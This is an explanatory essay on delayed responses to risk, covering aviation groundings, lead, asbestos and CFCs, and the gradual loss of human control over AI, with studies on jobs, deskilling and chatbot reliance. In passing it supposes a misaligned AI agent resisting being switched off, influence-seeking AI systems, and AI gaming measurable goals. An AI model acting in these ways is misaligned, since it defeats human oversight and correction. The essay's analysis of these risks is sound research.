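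Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already have a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess. An evaluator with such ties could notice a danger as quickly as anyone else, but governments and the public might take longer to believe its reassurances.

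### When governments have acted within hours or days

Governments sometimes respond quickly. The 9/11 Commission found that the Federal Aviation Administration ordered every aircraft over the United States to land 56 minutes after the first plane hit the World Trade Center. Nobody had given such an order before, and Ben Sliney, the official who gave it, was on his first day in the job. About 4,500 aircraft landed without incident.

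| Case | Immediate cause | Action | Time taken | Earlier warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding of aircraft, 2001 | First plane hits the World Trade Center, 8:46 a.m. on 11 September | All aircraft ordered to land, 9:42 a.m. | 56 minutes | Intelligence reports that summer |
| Grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX, 2019 | Second crash, 10 March | China grounds it on 11 March, the EU on 12 March and the US on 13 March | One to three days | First crash, 29 October 2018 |
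| US bank rescue law, 2008 | Lehman Brothers fails, 15 September | Law signed, 3 October | 18 days | Credit markets seize up, August 2007 |

In each case people acted quickly after an indisputable disaster but had done much less about the earlier warnings. The United States grounded the 737 MAX 135 days after the first crash and three days after the second, which killed 157 people. Counted from the first warning, the response was about as slow as the reaction to some of the AI incidents.

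Officials also had simple measures that worked before they understood the cause. Grounding aircraft prevents anyone from crashing them into buildings, whoever planned the attack. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX first, and the investigation, repairs and approval needed before it could carry passengers in the United States again then took 20 months. Acting before finding the cause saved far more time than a faster investigation could have.

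Clear legal authority helped as well. Aviation regulators already had the power to ground aircraft. The day after Lehman failed, the Federal Reserve used its existing emergency powers to lend $85 billion to the insurer AIG. The $700 billion rescue of the banks, however, needed a new law. The House rejected the first version on 29 September, and share prices fell so sharply that it passed a revised version four days later. Treasury staff could work from a plan for such a rescue that they had drafted that April.

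AI has some of the same advantages. Few companies can build the most capable models, and they can switch off a hosted model within hours, even if they don't know why it is misbehaving. But no American official has an established power to order a shutdown that is comparable to the power to ground aircraft. The EU can require a developer to withdraw a general-purpose model from the market, but this would do little about a model running only inside the company.

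The comparison with grounding aircraft fails for an AI system that has already escaped, because pilots obeyed the order to land but a misaligned agent might resist being switched off. If the first undeniable disaster is also the point of no return, even a response that begins an hour later will be too late.

### The cost of acting early

Acting before a disaster means acting on weaker evidence. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but cannot foresee its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the effects are clear, so many people and industries depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. This is now called the *Collingridge dilemma*.

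The European Commission proposed the AI Act early, but without rules for the general-purpose models that soon became the main concern. Because lawmakers were still negotiating the Act, they could add those rules. If they had passed the original proposal quickly, they would probably have had to amend it almost immediately.

Early action can also cause harm. In 1976 a new strain of swine flu killed an American soldier, and the government began a programme to vaccinate the whole country. More than 40 million people got the vaccine, which caused a paralysing illness in about one in 100,000 of them. The pandemic never came, and the government stopped the programme that December. Most of its experts had advised it to go ahead, and the decision would have looked wise if a severe pandemic had come.

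People who respond to the first sign of danger will inevitably respond to some false alarms. In the earlier example that began with a 10% chance that a dangerous AI system is near, the first incident raises the chance only to 18%, so acting then would be unnecessary more than four times in five. But if people waited a year for the fourth incident, capability would double three times.

Collingridge recommended choosing measures that are easy to correct if they turn out to be wrong. By that standard, a permanent ban on AI would be a poor early measure. Incident reports, emergency plans and research into ways to verify a pause would be good ones, because little is lost if the danger is not real. Chan and colleagues similarly propose that governments prepare their measures in advance and activate them as evidence emerges. Governments would then do much of the agreeing and deciding before a warning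 arrives. But a government could misuse these powers to slow every company except one it favoured.

Christiano thinks AI companies should probably slow down now, until they and governments have the security and risk management to stop later if necessary (Christiano and Wiblin). The main drawback is that people would wait longer for the benefits of AI, possibly for no reason. Companies could speed up again if the danger proved smaller than he fears, although the overhang built up in the meantime might make progress faster than before.

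## Harms that appear decades after their cause: lead, asbestos and CFCs

Deaths from asbestos can come 40 years after exposure, compared with about three weeks between infection and death for COVID-19. A government that waits for asbestos deaths before acting has therefore already allowed most of the harm. *Committed harm* is the harm that past exposure will still cause even if all exposure stops today. For someone who later dies of an asbestos cancer, it may be too late to prevent the death decades before the first symptom.

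### How latency hides harm

*Latency* is the delay between a cause and its visible harm. Suppose exposure doubles every T years and harm appears L years after exposure. The harm people see today then reflects the exposure of L years ago, which was

2^(−L/T)

times today's. If exposure doubles every ten years and the latency is 30, this is one eighth.

If exposure has always grown at this rate, seven eighths of all the harm already caused has yet to appear. When the first 1,000 people have fallen ill, another 7,000 will too, even if exposure stops at once, and the number of new cases each year will keep rising for 30 years. If governments take ten years to agree on a ban and exposure keeps doubling, the total will be 16,000. Real latencies vary from person to person, so the rise and fall in cases would be smoother than this.

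The faster exposure grows, the smaller the share of its eventual harm that is already visible. If harm appears 30 years after exposure, visible harm reflects 1/8 of today's exposure when exposure doubles every ten years, but only 1/64 when it doubles every five. Pick-upau's *The cost of ignoring the warning signs* (2013) reports that the European Environment Agency (EEA), an EU body, has argued that technologies now spread faster than they used to, so their risks may outpace society's response.

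### Leaded petrol

In 1921 Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, found that a compound called tetraethyl lead stopped car engines from knocking, which happens when fuel ignites too early. Cars released the lead in their exhaust, and people breathed it in or swallowed it with dust. Lead damages the developing brain, and researchers have found no safe level. The damage is usually too slight to notice in any one child, so the evidence took decades to gather even though the damage itself did not take decades to occur.

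In *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, Needleman and Gee recount that the first warning came in 1922, when the chemist Mansfield Clark told the US Public Health Service that lead dust on busy streets would be a serious menace to public health. Midgley assured the service that the average street would probably have too little lead to detect, but admitted that nobody had done any experiments. In October 1924 five men at a Standard Oil laboratory in New Jersey died of lead poisoning within days, and 35 others had severe symptoms. At least six more had died at two other plants. The companies replied that these men had handled the concentrated additive, and that drivers and pedestrians would take in far less.

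Experts debated the safety of leaded petrol at a one-day conference in May 1925. Emery Hayhurst, a state health official who was also a paid consultant to the additive's manufacturer, argued that 27 months of public use should have been enough to reveal any poisoning. But that is too short a test for a poison that builds up in the body. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that the harm would grow so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed.

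A government committee then spent seven months studying 252 drivers, garage staff and factory workers. It found no good grounds for a ban, but warned that longer exposure might still cause disease and asked for the research to continue. The government never followed this up, and for the next 40 years industry paid for all the studies of the additive.

The industry's main expert, Robert Kehoe, found lead in factory workers who did not handle the additive, and later in farmers in a remote part of Mexico. He concluded that some lead in the body was natural and harmless. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson showed that modern people carried about 600 times as much lead as their pre-industrial ancestors. Kehoe had been comparing exposed people with other exposed people, which made the effects of lead look smaller than they were.

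Herbert Needleman's 1979 study of children's milk teeth linked higher lead levels to a loss of about five IQ points. Industry called this loss small. But on a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, a five-point fall in the average raises the share of children scoring below 70 from 2.3% to 4.8% and cuts the share above 130 from 2.3% to 1%. Needleman co-wrote the European Environment Agency's account of this dispute, so he is not a neutral source on it, but later studies found harm at even lower levels of lead.

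By then the United States was already removing lead from petrol, partly because lead ruins the catalytic converters that carmakers needed to meet a 1970 law on air pollution. The Environmental Protection Agency ordered a gradual reduction in 1973. The industry sued, but in 1976 an appeal court upheld the order and accepted that the agency could act before harm occurred. Between 1976 and 1980 the amount of lead used in petrol fell by half, and the average American's blood lead fell by 37%.

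The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in July 2021. Much of the lead is still in the soil, and the damage to people's brains is mostly permanent. Michael McFarland and colleagues estimated in 2022 that more than 170 million Americans alive in 2015 had harmful levels of lead in their blood as young children.

### Asbestos

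Asbestos is a group of fibrous, heat-resistant minerals that companies used in insulation, brake linings and building materials. Inhaled fibres can stay in the lungs for decades. They cause lung cancer, asbestosis (scarring of the lungs) and mesothelioma, a normally very rare cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen.

Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was injuring workers. In 1906 a London doctor, Montague Murray, told a government inquiry about a patient who said that the other nine people in his workroom had died at around the age of 30. Nobody checked the patient's account. Murray added that factories now took more care over dust, so the disease was less likely.

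For most of the 20th century, people answered reports of asbestos disease by saying that working conditions had improved since the sick workers were exposed. Gee and Greenberg, in *Asbestos*, call the problem behind this reassurance the "latency lacuna". Because the disease appears many years after exposure, an employer can always make this claim, and nobody can test it for another 20 to 40 years. By then conditions may have improved again, and the employer can repeat it. The employer may be right that the risk has fallen, but that does not show that the remaining risk is small.

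In 1930 two government inspectors published a study of 363 asbestos workers. Asbestosis affected 66% of those who had worked with asbestos for at least 20 years, but none of those who had worked with it for less than four. A survey of a new factory would therefore have found no asbestosis. The overall rate of 25% was probably too low, because the inspectors examined only current employees and so missed anyone who had left because of illness.

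Britain introduced the world's first asbestos dust rules in 1931, but they covered only parts of the manufacturing process. The authorities brought just two prosecutions between 1931 and 1968. The rules did not protect insulation workers, who were at greater risk than factory workers.

The evidence on cancer came later. In 1955 Richard Doll found that people who had worked in one British factory for 20 years or more had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer. In 1960 J. C. Wagner and colleagues published their study of mesothelioma in South Africa's asbestos mining districts. Gee and Greenberg write that Wagner's team traced earlier exposure to asbestos in all but two of 47 cases. Some patients had never worked with asbestos but had played on waste heaps as children. A few months of exposure seemed to be enough to cause the cancer, which appeared about 40 years later on average.

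By 1964, most experts accepted that asbestos caused mesothelioma, but imports into what is now the EU did not peak until the mid-1970s. Britain banned all forms of asbestos in 1999, and the EU required its members to do so by 2005. The United States did not ban the last type still in use there until 2024, and gave some companies years to comply. Mesothelioma still killed more than 2,000 people a year in Great Britain in the early 2020s, over two decades after Britain's ban.

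The Netherlands banned asbestos in 1993, and its government expected 52,600 victims between 1969 and 2030. A study for Greenpeace, cited by Gee and Greenberg, estimated that a ban in 1965 would have saved about 34,000 of them. Even on this campaign group's figures, more than a third would have fallen ill anyway, presumably because most of them had already breathed in the fibres by then.

### CFCs

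Midgley also helped develop chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), a family of gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. They are neither toxic nor flammable, and they are so stable that they can last 50 to 100 years. This gives them time to drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which shields people from the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. The reaction does not use up the chlorine, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

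Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out in 1974 that CFCs could destroy ozone in the stratosphere, before anyone had measured a loss. The United States banned CFCs as spray-can propellants in 1978, and the European Community adopted a voluntary limit on production in 1979, according to the University of Leicester's *Ozone and CFC's*. Companies could still use CFCs for most other purposes.

In 1985 Joe Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that spring ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40% since the 1970s. Scientists had correctly warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, but they had expected a much smaller and slower loss because they did not know about chemical reactions that take place on cloud particles in very cold air.

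Governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to halve the use of the main CFCs in developed countries by the end of the century. They later tightened this to a complete phase-out, by 1996 in developed countries and by 2010 in the rest of the world.

The damage continued because the gases were already in the air. The ozone hole of October 2006 was the largest recorded up to then, even though emissions had been falling for years (European Commission, 2016). A 2022 assessment for the United Nations projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level in about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. Skin cancer adds a further delay, and the European Environment Agency expected the effect on it to peak around 2050, 63 years after the Protocol, although it thought the increase would be very limited if countries kept to the controls.

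### Why governments restricted CFCs sooner

| | Lead in petrol (US) | Asbestos (UK) | CFCs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First credible warning | 1922, a chemist writes to the Public Health Service | 1898, Deane's report | 1974, Molina and Rowland |
| First binding restriction | 1973 | 1931, dust in factories | 1978, US spray cans |
| Strong evidence of the wider harm | 1979, Needleman | 1960, Wagner | 1985, ozone hole |
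| Ban takes effect | 1996 | 1999 | 1996, developed countries |
| From warning to ban | 74 years | 101 years | 22 years |

One reason for the difference is that the harm from CFCs was easier to see. Scientists could measure ozone directly, and people who knew no chemistry could understand satellite maps of the ozone hole. Nobody had to prove that CFCs had caused a particular person's illness.

Individual cases were much harder to attribute to asbestos or lead. Gee and Greenberg report that asbestos alone multiplied the risk of lung cancer by about five, smoking alone by about ten and the two together by more than 50. A company could therefore blame a worker's lung cancer on cigarettes. Mesothelioma was better evidence because it was so rare without asbestos. Almost everyone had been exposed to lead, and a child's lower IQ could have had many other causes.

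Producers' behaviour explains less of the difference between the three cases than it seems to, because companies disputed the evidence in all of them. DuPont, which made both tetraethyl lead and CFCs, questioned the ozone theory in the 1970s but supported international limits by 1986.

Substitutes existed in all three cases too. Midgley had promoted blends of petrol and alcohol in 1921, before General Motors invested in lead. In 1933 the US government tested such a blend and found that it performed almost exactly as well as leaded petrol, but nobody published the results. Some American oil refineries used mineral wool instead of asbestos in the 1940s.

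Whether the producer could profit from the substitute may have mattered more. DuPont could expect to sell new chemicals in place of CFCs. Needleman recalled a DuPont employee telling him over dinner that the company would not spend $100 million on a safer petrol additive, because it expected petrol sales to level off. One remembered conversation is weak evidence, but it fits the company's behaviour.

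Luck also mattered. Farman, in *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone*, credited "good fortune rather than good judgement" for the prospect of an end to the problem. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, pointed out that bromine destroys ozone far more effectively than chlorine. He thought that if industry had based its gases on bromine, a catastrophic ozone hole would have covered the whole world in the 1970s, before scientists knew enough to explain it.

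### Whether earlier action was justified at the time

The warnings look obvious now partly because people know which ones were right. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, two volumes of case studies published in 2001 and 2013, is open to the objection that it relies on hindsight, because in nearly all its cases authorities ignored a real danger. The agency acknowledges that most contributors had taken part in the events and held strong views, and that some of the harms could not have been foreseen.

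A fairer test is which measures the evidence of the time supported. In 1906 a doctor's account of one patient and a French inspector's report of about 50 deaths were too little evidence to justify a ban on asbestos, but enough to justify better ventilation and a survey of the workers, which would have cost little if the dust had proved harmless. By 1930 the government's own study justified strict enforcement of the dust rules.

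The case for banning asbestos in the 1960s was strong but less one-sided. *The Lancet* argued in 1967 that outlawing asbestos completely would be "ludicrous", because asbestos could save more lives than it endangered. Gee and Greenberg accept that asbestos brake linings saved lives, which was a reason to exempt some uses from a ban. But they write that the journal grossly underestimated the harm and offered little evidence that asbestos was irreplaceable.

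The 1925 committee on lead had asked for long-term research, so failing to fund any was a mistake even by the standards of the time. It is harder to say whether the government should also have kept leaded petrol off the market. The case for doing so is stronger because alcohol blends existed, though they cost more.

Early action can also limit harms that nobody has discovered yet. Gee and Greenberg point out that stricter dust controls against asbestosis would have prevented some of the later cancers. IGSD's *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment* describes how CFCs turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. The Montreal Protocol therefore slowed global warming as well as protecting the ozone layer.

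People have to weigh these benefits against the false alarms. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the second volume, Hansen and Tickner examined 88 cases in which critics said that fears about health or the environment had been exaggerated. They found only four in which a government had regulated a danger that turned out not to be real: the 1976 swine flu programme, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, limits on irradiated food and a response to a maize disease. They classed about a third of the cases as real risks, including ozone depletion and asbestos in schools, and another third as undecided.

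The four false alarms that Hansen and Tickner found among 88 cases don't show how often early warnings turn out to be false. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted and scientists had since become highly confident that the danger was not real. Of the 32 cases they classed as either "real risk" or "false positive", four, or one in eight, were false positives. Even this figure depends on their judgment, which they admit is partly subjective. They also started from a list of critics' complaints, which leaves out both false alarms that nobody complained about and the many warnings that nobody disputed.

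The EEA may have raised a false alarm of its own. It warned in 2007, 2009 and 2011 that mobile phones might cause cancers of the head, and Hansen and Tickner listed the question as undecided. A 2024 review for the World Health Organization found no link between mobile phones and brain cancer. But the EEA had mainly suggested mild precautions, such as using a headset, so people who followed its advice lost very little.

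## AI harms that build up without a triggering event

Lead, asbestos and CFCs did their damage slowly, but scientists could eventually point to sick workers or a hole in the ozone layer. Some researchers think AI could cause a catastrophe without ever producing such clear evidence. People would gradually lose the ability to correct mistakes, through changes that each looked like an improvement at the time.

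Suppose a company with 100 engineers gives more and more of their work to AI and stops training new engineers. It saves money every year. If 8% of the engineers leave each year, 43 remain after ten years and 19 after twenty. If each engineer can train one newcomer every three years, getting back to 100 takes nearly four years if the company starts after ten years, and more than seven if it starts after twenty. A company that could survive only five years of rebuilding would lose the ability to recover in the fourteenth year, although nothing unusual would happen that year.

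In the worked example, the response always took 24 months. Here the response time grows, because each year of reliance on AI adds about four months to the time needed to undo that reliance.

People who benefit from AI may also oppose giving it up. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano compared large-scale use of AI to delegating work to 100 billion employees. He thought people would eventually be unable to reverse this, because almost everyone doing anything in the world, including the AI workers, would not want them to.

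### Three accounts of gradual loss of control

Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like* starts from the fact that machine learning works best on goals that people can measure quickly. It is easier to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime, and easier to persuade someone than to help them find out what is true. As AI gets better at pursuing the measurable goals, the measurements stop reflecting what people care about. For example, a police force might reduce complaints by suppressing them.

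People can correct such problems for a while, but eventually the system becomes too complicated for them to understand. Christiano thinks most people may never agree that things have gone wrong. Many would be getting richer, and experts could reasonably disagree about whether the situation was bad.

The second half of his essay describes a more sudden failure, caused by AI systems that seek influence. There he warns that if people are good at stopping small failures, they may never see the medium-sized ones that would persuade them to do more.

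Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes *decisive* risks, which are abrupt, large-scale events, from *accumulative* ones. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions weaken society until a further event causes an irreversible collapse. Her example is set in 2040, when fake content has ruined public debate, criminals attack power grids through household devices, surveillance has destroyed trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. The triggering event in her account comes too late to serve as a warning. It could be quite small, since the damage depends mostly on how fragile society has already become.

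*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that the economy, culture and the state serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people to function, and that this reason would disappear if AI took over the work.

About 60% of American output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. Companies mostly produce what people want because people earn money and spend it. If AI does the work, less of the money goes to workers, and companies have less reason to produce what workers need. Kulveit and colleagues present a simple model in which wages rise during the early stages of automation and collapse before it is complete, so someone watching wages would be reassured for most of that time.

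Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an idea that destroyed its followers tended to die out. AI systems can write, select and pass on material themselves, which weakens this limit. An early, fairly harmless case was "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's chatbot adopted in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, the posts became training data, and models from other companies now take on the same character with little prompting.

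The state depends on people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to one funded by oil, which has less need to listen to its citizens. Trying to fix one system can also weaken another. For example, if a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, it makes up for lost wages but leaves people dependent on a state that no longer needs their taxes or work.

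### Whether people would notice and resist

Kulveit and colleagues argue that even if people notice what is happening, they may not be able to stop it by voting or shopping differently. A company that keeps people in charge of its decisions may lose business to one that does not, and a country that restricts AI may fall behind its rivals. Companies that profit from AI can also spend the money on lobbying and advertising. Consumer boycotts of these companies become weaker as people's share of total spending falls.

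Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group describe only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out the strikes, protest movements and political conflicts that have often changed the course of earlier technologies. He expects the mere anticipation of powerful AI to cause serious social upheaval, possibly before the technology arrives.

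This is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth or inevitable. But resistance can work only while people still have enough power. Workers can't stop production by striking once the company has replaced them, for example. Resistance also has to be aimed at the right thing, and Christiano expects popular movements for reform to arise but to be mostly poorly directed.

Pensioners are a partial counterexample to the claim that states neglect people whose work they do not need. Many democracies treat pensioners generously because they vote. But these states still rely on younger workers and officials, many of whom have elderly parents and expect to retire themselves. Nobody knows whether voting alone would protect people if the state needed hardly anyone's work.

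### Whether aligned AI would solve the problem

Christiano describes his scenarios as likely if researchers fail to build AI that tries to do what its users want. Kulveit and colleagues think that building such AI would not be enough, because people as a whole could lose influence even if every system followed its instructions. For example, an AI that faithfully serves a company will help it replace staff and lobby against regulation if that is what the company wants.

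The strongest reply is that aligned AI could also warn people about this and help them cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues themselves propose AI delegates that would represent individuals in negotiations too fast or complex for them to follow. Such delegates would help most if everyone had a good one. If a company could afford far more capable systems than its critics could, aligned AI might widen the gap between them.

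Alignment would still reduce the danger. Influence-seeking systems could exploit a society dependent on AI, and they would be much harder to remove than a bad policy.

### Evidence on jobs

The most detailed evidence on young workers comes from the payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at a fixed set of American firms. It ranked occupations by how many of their tasks language models could help with, and compared the most exposed two fifths with the rest.

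Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the occupations more exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Their employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones. Older workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms rose by 6%.

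The gap came from reduced hiring rather than dismissals. It is a good example of harm without a triggering event, because a graduate who is not hired usually cannot tell whether AI was the reason. Brynjolfsson and colleagues first reported the pattern in August 2025, 33 months after ChatGPT's release.

AI may not have caused all of it. The economists Lambert and Schindler found that the link between AI exposure and employment was much weaker after they accounted for remote work, which may make firms less willing to hire beginners. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this and other explanations by comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth.

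| Factor taken into account | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| None | 18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points |
| Remote work, using Lambert and Schindler's measure | 15 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9 points |
| All three | 8 points |

Remote work explains little of the gap in these data. Lambert and Schindler may have reached a different result because they used online professional profiles and job advertisements instead of payrolls. Education explains more of it, but this is hard to interpret. Something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, may have hurt graduates, or AI may be best at the kind of knowledge people learn at university. With all three factors included, the remaining gap could be due to chance.

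The ADP firms also differ from the wider economy. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points at these firms and 2 points in a national survey. The survey gap was too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources agreed closely for professional, information and financial services. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, says other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain.

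Even if AI caused the whole gap, the gap could reflect a painful adjustment like those that followed earlier technologies, rather than people losing control of the economy. A lasting fall in the share of income paid to workers would be better evidence for Kulveit's account.

### Evidence on skills

In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined whether doctors lose skills when they use AI. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI tool that highlights possible growths during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. Doctors then used it on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool's introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

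Before the doctors started using AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, the figure was 22.4% among 648 patients they examined without AI, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The patients could not have known that a doctor had missed an adenoma, and nobody could easily trace a cancer years later to a decline in the doctor's skill.

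The study doesn't prove that AI caused the decline, because the researchers did not randomly choose which doctors would start using it. The centres also did many more colonoscopies in the second period, counting those with AI, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. Three months is too short to show whether the effect grows or fades. All 19 doctors were experienced, so the study doesn't show what happens to trainees who have always had AI and may never acquire the skill.

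### Evidence on reliance on chatbots

Also in 2025, Cathy Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for four weeks. They randomly assigned them to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. People who used the chatbot more were lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more emotionally. But the participants chose how much to use it, so people who were already lonely may have used it more.

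In January 2026, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues published a study of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Two of the colleagues, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*. The team used AI to look for conversations that could distort a person's beliefs, values or actions, such as those in which Claude confirmed a delusion or wrote personal messages that the user sent unchanged.

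Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in about one conversation in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 77,000 such cases daily. Potentially disempowering conversations became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Users rated them more highly than other conversations, so complaints and ratings would be a poor way to discover the problem.

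The study measured potential for harm, and the researchers could rarely see what people did afterwards. The increase might also reflect a change in who used Claude or what they discussed. People also rely on doctors and lawyers, so asking for advice is not itself a loss of control. It would be more worrying if people could no longer tell when the advice was bad or manage without it.

### Why rules that wait for an incident fail

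California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk partly by the damage from a *single incident*, with a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in losses. Ten thousand separate losses of $1 million would total $10 billion without meeting that definition. Reporting deadlines of 15 days or 72 hours also don't help when there is no event to count from.

Investigators also need a specific incident to examine. After the Hugging Face hack, they could identify the agents, read their messages and recommend repairs. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as having no single responsible agent and no defining event. Managing it would therefore fall largely to those who decide how society uses AI and how people's needs are met. A developer could fix every fault in its model without changing the incentive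 to replace people with it.

### Indicators, thresholds and cumulative limits

Governments could track slow changes directly. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of economic output, the proportion of major company decisions that AI makes, how much popular content people still create, and whether laws are becoming too complex to understand. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab already tracks changes in jobs through its *Canaries Dashboard*, which it updates monthly. The lab follows groups such as young workers in occupations exposed to AI as a possible early sign of wider changes.

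People can disagree about the starting point for such an indicator. Young workers in the most exposed occupations gained about 13 points on those in the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, and then lost about 30. That leaves them about 17 points below where they were before the pandemic, so an alarm set at a 20-point fall would have gone off only if the fall was measured from the peak. The choice of method also matters. Using data up to July 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues first reported a 13% decline and later a 15% gap.

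Indicators can also become targets, which is the problem Christiano describes. If a government judged companies by the share of decisions that people approve, companies could have staff approve thousands of AI decisions a day without reading them. The indicator would look healthy even though nobody was exercising judgment.

An indicator is more likely to lead to action if people agree in advance on a threshold and on what will happen when it is crossed. For instance, a government could commit to paying for trainee positions if the employment gap stayed above 20% for a year. This would avoid an argument about whether the situation was serious enough to act on, at the moment when companies had the most to lose from admitting that it was.

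False alarms are a serious drawback. Suppose a government checks 20 indicators every quarter, and each has a 1% chance of crossing its threshold by accident. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 55%. Requiring two crossings in a row reduces this to under 1% if the errors are independent, but it delays real warnings by three months. A disturbance such as the pandemic can also distort an indicator for years, so waiting one more quarter would often not help. Kasirzadeh thinks thresholds need regular updating as AI and society change, which is sensible but also allows officials to raise a threshold whenever an indicator is about to cross it.

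Cumulative limits restrict the total rather than each step. Under radiation rules, for example, a worker who has reached the permitted dose has to stop even if the next task would add very little. A hospital could similarly require its doctors to do at least a fifth of their colonoscopies without AI, however useful AI would be in a particular case. Some patients might then get a worse examination so that doctors keep their skills.

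Human influence has no common unit of measurement, unlike radiation doses. Nobody knows how to add a lost trainee job to a law that AI drafted, so a limit on the total loss of influence would have to be a set of separate limits for particular activities. Kulveit and colleagues expect restrictions on AI to be mostly temporary, because the more they cost, the more companies and countries will try to avoid them.

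For essential services, a limit on recovery time would be more practical. A regulator could require a bank or power company to show each year that its staff can run the service without AI, or can relearn how within a fixed period. In the engineers example, this test would reveal the growing recovery time years before the fourteenth. It would not measure a loss of political influence, and companies could prepare specially for it, but people would not have to agree on whether AI is good or bad overall to adopt it.

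### How takeoff speed changes the problem

Slower progress gives researchers time to find such harms. Budzyń and colleagues' data ended in March 2022, but the study came out in August 2025, 41 months later. If AI capability doubled every four months, it would double about ten times in that period, and doctors might be using very different tools by the time they read the results. Payroll data are available much sooner. The figures published in August 2026 went up to June, though the pattern still took years to become clear.

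But slow progress also gives people time to get used to depending on AI. If careers last 40 years and people retire at a steady rate, seven eighths of the workforce will remember working without AI after a five-year takeoff, but only a quarter will after a 30-year one. By then few people could do the work without AI or teach others to, and schools and companies would have stopped preparing people to work that way.

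A very fast takeoff might leave little time for this kind of dependence to develop. Christiano says his scenario assumes fairly broad use of AI, which is less likely the faster AI progresses. If takeoff is fast enough, he expects much the same problems to occur inside an AI company instead of across the world. People outside the company would keep their skills but have much less time to use them.

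At intermediate speeds, the two problems could combine. Companies can stop hiring beginners within months, while training an experienced replacement takes years. Suppose AI improved quickly for five years and governments needed ten to agree on a response. Most experienced workers would still be working when it became clear that people were losing control, but many would have retired before the response began.
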